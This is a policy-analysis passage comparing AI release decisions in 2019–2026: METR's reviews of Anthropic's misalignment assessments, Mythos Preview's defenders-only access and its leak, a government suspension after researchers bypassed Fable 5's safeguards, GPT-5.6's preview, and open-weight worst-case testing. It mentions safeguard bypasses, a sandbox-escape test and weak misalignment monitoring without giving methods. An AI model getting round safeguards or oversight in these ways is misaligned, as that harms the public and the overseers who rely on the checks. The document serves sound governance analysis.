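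Liability after an attack is also difficult to establish because victims must show which model the attacker used and what difference it made. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) consider liability for the biological risks of AI models as part of a wider plan that also covers attribution, which means tracing an attack to its source. Charging developers in advance does not require tracing anyone, but it does not settle whether they have the authority to impose the risk, because a rich developer could pay the full price and still impose it on people who had no say.

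### Outside review of an AI company

AI companies have begun to let outsiders check their risk assessments. In the best-documented example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed parts of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report that autumn.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examines misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the company's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

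The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think, which is a good argument for letting reviewers see such material. Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments.

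METR's review did not cover misuse, which is the danger in the release case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats misalignment separately from chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report's most serious disclosure was in the weapons section. For eleven months, until April 2026, the filters meant to stop a model from helping to make a biological weapon did not run on conversations with contractors. A reader who knew only that METR had reviewed the report and broadly agreed about the risk could easily have assumed that METR had checked the weapons section too.

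METR has since had much more access. From October 15, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors and had no veto over publication of their risk analysis, the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. In November, METR publicly disagreed with the company. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

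Outside assessors can be given access to evidence that they aren't allowed to publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can develop proper safety standards this way. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so outside experts need to see the evidence and debate it.

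Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, denies that METR can act as a check. METR has too few staff, and it has acknowledged that some of them have strong social ties to AI company employees, some of whom share its research centre. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The November disagreement suggests that METR is more independent than this implies. Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, is harder to answer. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank cannot send its supervisors away. METR can tell the public that a risk is too high, but it cannot stop the company from taking it.

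## How AI developers and researchers have decided what to release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several convincing paragraphs from a short prompt. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions, then released the others in stages over the next nine months. OpenAI set this schedule itself, though the risk fell mainly on ordinary readers.

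*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) describes how OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model divided AI researchers. Some supported OpenAI, while one critic suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype. Two graduate students released their own copy in August 2019. When OpenAI published the full version that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This doesn't show that the caution was foolish, because a harm with a 1% chance of happening usually won't happen, whether or not anyone takes precautions.

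Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that a developer can limit what it releases, when it releases it and who gets it. OpenAI mainly limited the timing. In more recent decisions about far more capable models, developers have also limited what they release and who gets it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not offer to the general public. The model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and often turn them into working attacks, with very little human help. These capabilities can help defenders repair software, but they can also help attackers break into it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives these capabilities as the main reason for the restriction.

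Anthropic instead gave about 50 organisations access only for defensive cybersecurity work, under Project Glasswing. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

Besides withholding the model completely, Anthropic could have released it to everyone, with or without filters that block dangerous requests, or run the model itself and sent software makers a list of the flaws it found. The last option would have removed the risk of a leak through a partner, but Anthropic's staff would have struggled to check so much unfamiliar code. Anthropic said it needed better filters before any wide release. It explained its choice without estimating how many attacks each option would cause or prevent, so outsiders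 cannot check the comparison.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. The company had concluded that catastrophic risk from the model was low in each area it assessed under the policy, including chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated research. Anthropic deserves credit for holding the model back anyway, but the public depended on the judgement of a few executives, who could have chosen to sell it without breaking the policy.

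### How strong the evidence was

Mythos Preview solved every challenge Anthropic ran from a standard set of hacking puzzles, on every attempt, so the company no longer considers that test informative. Outside testers found it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, a task they thought would take an expert more than ten hours. But that network had no active defenders. The model also failed in a simulated industrial environment and could not find a new way out of a properly configured test system with up-to-date software.

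These results suggest a serious danger to poorly protected organisations and a less certain one to well-protected ones. They may understate what the model could do, because its performance was still improving when it reached the testers' computing limit.

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie complain that the public saw only a "highlight reel". Anthropic said that security contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's findings and agreed with its severity rating in 89% of cases, but did not say how often the model reported flaws that weren't there. If nine in ten of its raw reports were false alarms, defenders would have to check 100,000 reports to find 10,000 real flaws, while an attacker could stop at the first flaw that worked.

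Schneier and Lie also cite 181 working attacks that the model built from flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with two by Anthropic's previous flagship model. In a later version of that test, almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had already fixed. The test also left out some of the browser's protections. The number of attacks is good evidence of the model's skill, but not of how many separate dangers the public faces.

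Later evidence came from the partners. Mozilla used the model to find and repair 271 flaws in Firefox. Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. It gave no total for repairs and said that the slow part was now checking, reporting and fixing what the model found.

According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, attackers have exploited only 5% or 6% of discovered flaws. At that rate, they would have exploited 500 to 600 of the 10,000. But the rate has been low partly because turning a flaw into an attack takes skilled labour, which a model like this could replace. The historical rate therefore understates the value of repairing software before such models spread.

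### Who was protected first

Everyone who relies on computers was exposed to the risk, but many of them also benefited. Firefox users are safer once Mozilla fixes the browser, even if they don't know about Anthropic. They are better off than the 7.9 billion people in the release case who bear the risk and get nothing in return.

The benefit was smaller for people who depend on less common software. Schneier and Lie mention medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banks. They expect the model on its own to be weaker here because its training data included less of this software, but an attacker who knows the field could make up for that weakness. Just Security adds that many schools, hospitals and utilities run old systems for which no patches exist. European governments also complained that a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security.

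Anthropic's June expansion addressed some of these objections. It added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible, but a hospital that serves 50,000 people will never rank near the top, so it has to rely on its suppliers being chosen.

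### The leak, and the rivals that followed

Limiting access to vetted users can fail. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that a few unauthorised people, including one who worked for an Anthropic contractor, began using the model on the day of the announcement. They had reportedly not used it for attacks, but they still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating.

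The case for release rests on the assumption that vetting makes an attack ten times less likely, but nobody has published a comparable figure for Mythos Preview. A security executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that a leak was nearly inevitable. If each partner had an independent 2% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 64% with 50 partners and 98% with 200. Adding partners protects more software but makes a leak more likely.

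A leak is still less dangerous than a general release, because fewer people get the model and the company can cut off their access. But Anthropic chose to monitor partners' requests without blocking suspicious ones so that defenders could work freely, and this would also have let an intruder use the model freely until somebody noticed.

On June 2, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. On June 26, OpenAI reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that its new model was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of hacking skill while producing about a third as much text. OpenAI released the model broadly on July 9, which was 93 days after Anthropic's announcement. One benchmark doesn't establish that the models were equally dangerous, and OpenAI's model had filters and did not produce a complete attack on a browser in its tests. Still,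 defenders had about three months before comparable skill became generally available, and the value of the restriction depends mostly on how many flaws they fixed in that time.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic released two more models on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had no safeguards strong and precise enough for a wide release of models with such hacking abilities, and that as far as it knew, no other developer did either. For Fable 5, it largely sacrificed precision by setting the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless.

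Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it cut off every customer.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. On that evidence, the bypass added almost no risk.

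The administration disagreed. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's view that Anthropic's response to the concern had damaged the government's trust. There is also a reasonable precautionary argument for the order. On June 12, officials knew of one bypass and could not rule out a worse one, and they could restore access later but not undo an attack.

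That argument supports a short pause, but not one on these terms. The order excluded people by nationality, which is a poor predictor of who is likely to attack, and would have left American criminals with access if Anthropic had been able to tell its users' nationalities. It also took Mythos 5 away from defenders, although the reported bypass was of Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" two weeks later. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

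By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Users therefore continued to face more interruptions so that Fable 5 would not do something that other public models would still do.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but argued that it should do so through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. The government's letter had not explained its concern in detail. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an arbitrary form of licensing imposed after the fact, and suspected that the real motive was the administration's long dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Outsiders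 cannot test that suspicion while the government's evidence remains unpublished, which is a good reason to require officials to explain such decisions.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI began with a small group of partners on June 26 and said it had told the government about their participation. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported a tighter arrangement, which OpenAI had not expected, in which the government approved each of about 20 partners.

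OpenAI complied but objected that such a process should not become the norm, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) makes the case for broad access. The company rated the model's abilities in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry as "High", one level below the top of its scale. It found the model better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out real attacks on well-protected targets. Defenders would therefore gain more than attackers, but this advantage may not last, since later models may be better at attacking.

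The company had also spent over 700,000 hours of computing on automated attempts to defeat the model's safeguards across many kinds of request. This figure measures effort, so judging the model's safety also requires knowing how often the attempts succeeded and how serious the successes were.

The limited preview lasted 13 days. By the release case's figures, limiting access to vetted users for that long, instead of releasing openly, would prevent about three deaths but fail to avert about three others. A delay this short makes little direct difference, so its value depends on what testers learn. OpenAI published the system card on the first day of the preview, too early to report what they learned.

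An executive order of June 2 had called for a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. A later article on Just Security noted that the order disclaimed any mandatory licensing, which would have needed authority from Congress. But companies had just seen a competitor's models disappear overnight, and that precedent gave them reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

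According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, officials reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) still could not establish which models it covered. Without access to the rules, citizens can hardly hold the government accountable for how it applies them.

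### An open model and its worst case

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with open weights in August 2025. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model privately, remove its safeguards and train it further. OpenAI had postponed the release to run more safety tests, because it could not take the weights back once they were released.

Before releasing an open-weight model, OpenAI tested what a capable attacker might turn it into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Eric Wallace and colleagues, describes the method. The researchers retrained the model to be as useful as possible for tasks related to biological threats and for hacking contests. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger. On most of the biology tests, at least one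 open model from another developer nearly matched the retrained model without similar retraining. OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase what open models could do in biology but would not substantially advance those capabilities.

This is a much better test than asking the ordinary model dangerous questions and counting its refusals. It measures both how dangerous the model is in absolute terms and how much risk its release adds. But OpenAI ran the tests itself, and the result holds only for the retraining methods of 2025. An attacker can apply better methods to the same weights years later. The comparison with other open models also uses a baseline that can rise with each release.

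A developer can also make an open model less dangerous before releasing it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological threats from the training data of several models with 6.9 billion parameters. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of such material. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with earlier kinds of safeguard, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

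The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so the method offers little protection when an attacker already has the right documents. These models were also far smaller than gpt-oss-120b. Still, the results suggest that developers have an option besides full openness and vetted access. OpenAI had already filtered some hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data.

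### A biology paper with restricted data

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check for dangerous requests. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that publicly available AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that the software often failed to recognise them. They designed more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins but made none of them in a laboratory.

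The researchers could have published everything, published nothing or told only the companies involved. They first worked privately with the makers of screening software to repair the weakness. After the repairs, the software caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The researchers then published the finding but gave the sensitive data and methods to IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, which checks who requests them and why.

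Keeping quiet would not have removed the danger, because the AI tools were already public. Publishing the general finding gave DNA companies a reason to update their software, while the protein sequences would have been more useful to an attacker than to most readers. Everyone exposed to the risk also benefits from better screening. However, scientists who want to check the work must now apply for permission, and about 3% of the most worrying variants still escaped detection.

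The approach worked well partly because the defence was software, which its makers could fix before publication. Just Security similarly argues that Glasswing suits cybersecurity because a tool for finding flaws also helps people fix them.

### The case for openness

Restricting access may leave out most of the people who need protection. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations will need the most advanced security tools. If the number is 200,000, Glasswing's roughly 200 partners would be one in a thousand. The partners' repairs help many others, but each organisation also has its own programs, settings and old machines that no supplier will check for it. If OpenAI is right that current models favour defence, each month of delay gives defenders less time to use an advantage that may not last.

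Filters do not fully solve this problem, because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 block requests to find security flaws even when the purpose could be defensive. A hospital technician will probably accept the refusal, while a determined attacker will look for a bypass or use a model without filters. A safeguard can therefore hinder honest users more than the attackers it is meant to stop.

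Openness also lets outsiders check what a company says about its own product. Schneier and Lie could not determine how often Mythos Preview raised false alarms, and Anthropic had an interest in the answer because a model that seems dangerous also seems capable. The security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models, which suggests that the added risk was lower than it seemed. That inference is uncertain, because finding a flaw can be much easier when someone has already announced where it is. Researchers with access to Mythos Preview could have settled the question by running it and the smaller models on the same unfamiliar code.

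The concern about power is harder for a careful company to answer. Whittlestone and Ovadya warned in 2019 that restricting research could give a few wealthy groups and countries too much control over AI. In 2026, one company decided whose software to protect first, and one government then switched off a product that, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people could use. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. People who run an open model on their own computers don't have to hand over their data, and no official can take the model away. That permanence makes open release dangerous when an attacker has the model, but it also protects everyone else from arbitrary decisions.

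These arguments support different kinds of openness. Defenders mainly need broad access, which a company can provide without releasing the weights. Scientific checking requires published error rates, access for independent researchers, and sometimes the weights. Only the argument about power clearly requires that people be able to keep and run a model without anyone's permission.

That is a strong reason to publish the weights of models whose worst-case misuse is tolerable, as OpenAI tried to show was true of gpt-oss. It would have been a weaker reason to publish Mythos Preview in April, when the people who could repair thousands of serious flaws didn't yet know about them. Victims of the resulting attacks could also have objected to other people's power over them, and an attacker is even less accountable than a company. Waiting until defenders had repaired the flaws would have kept much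 of the benefit of openness at a lower risk, but only if the company had eventually released the model.

### The decisions compared

The public record contains the least information about the options that decision-makers rejected. None of them published a forecast of the harm and benefit of each option like the one in the release case. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so some decision-makers may not have compared their options this way even in private. The table therefore gives judgements based on the published evidence and marks where that evidence is insufficient.

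| Decision | Best available option? | Do those exposed benefit? | Added risk | Robust to uncertainty? | Legitimate authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, staged release (2019) | Plausibly, since delay cost little | Slightly | Probably small | Yes, as OpenAI could pause between stages | Weak: the company decided alone |
| gpt-oss-120b, open weights (2025) | Too little evidence on the alternatives | Yes, if they can use it or services built on it | Small in OpenAI's own tests | Weak: nobody can recall the copies | Weak: the company decided alone |
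| Protein-screening paper, restricted data (2025) | Probably | Yes, through better screening | Probably low after the repairs | Yes, as access can widen later | Moderate: authors, a journal and an outside body shared the decisions |
| Mythos Preview, defenders only (April 2026) | Better than general release; too little evidence on the other options | Yes for users of common software, less for others | Much less than general release; the effect of leaks is unknown | Fairly: Anthropic could widen or end access, but vetting failed at least once | Weak: the company chose whom to protect first |
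| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Doubtful, since a narrower order was possible | Doubtful, since defenders lost access too | Little prevented, by Anthropic's tests; the government's evidence is unpublished | Yes as a short pause | Mixed: an elected government, but no published reasons |
| GPT-5.6, limited preview (June 2026) | Too little evidence on what the preview revealed | Yes, after a short delay | Low during the preview; too little evidence on the broad release | Yes, as OpenAI could widen access in steps | Mixed: government involvement, but no published rules |
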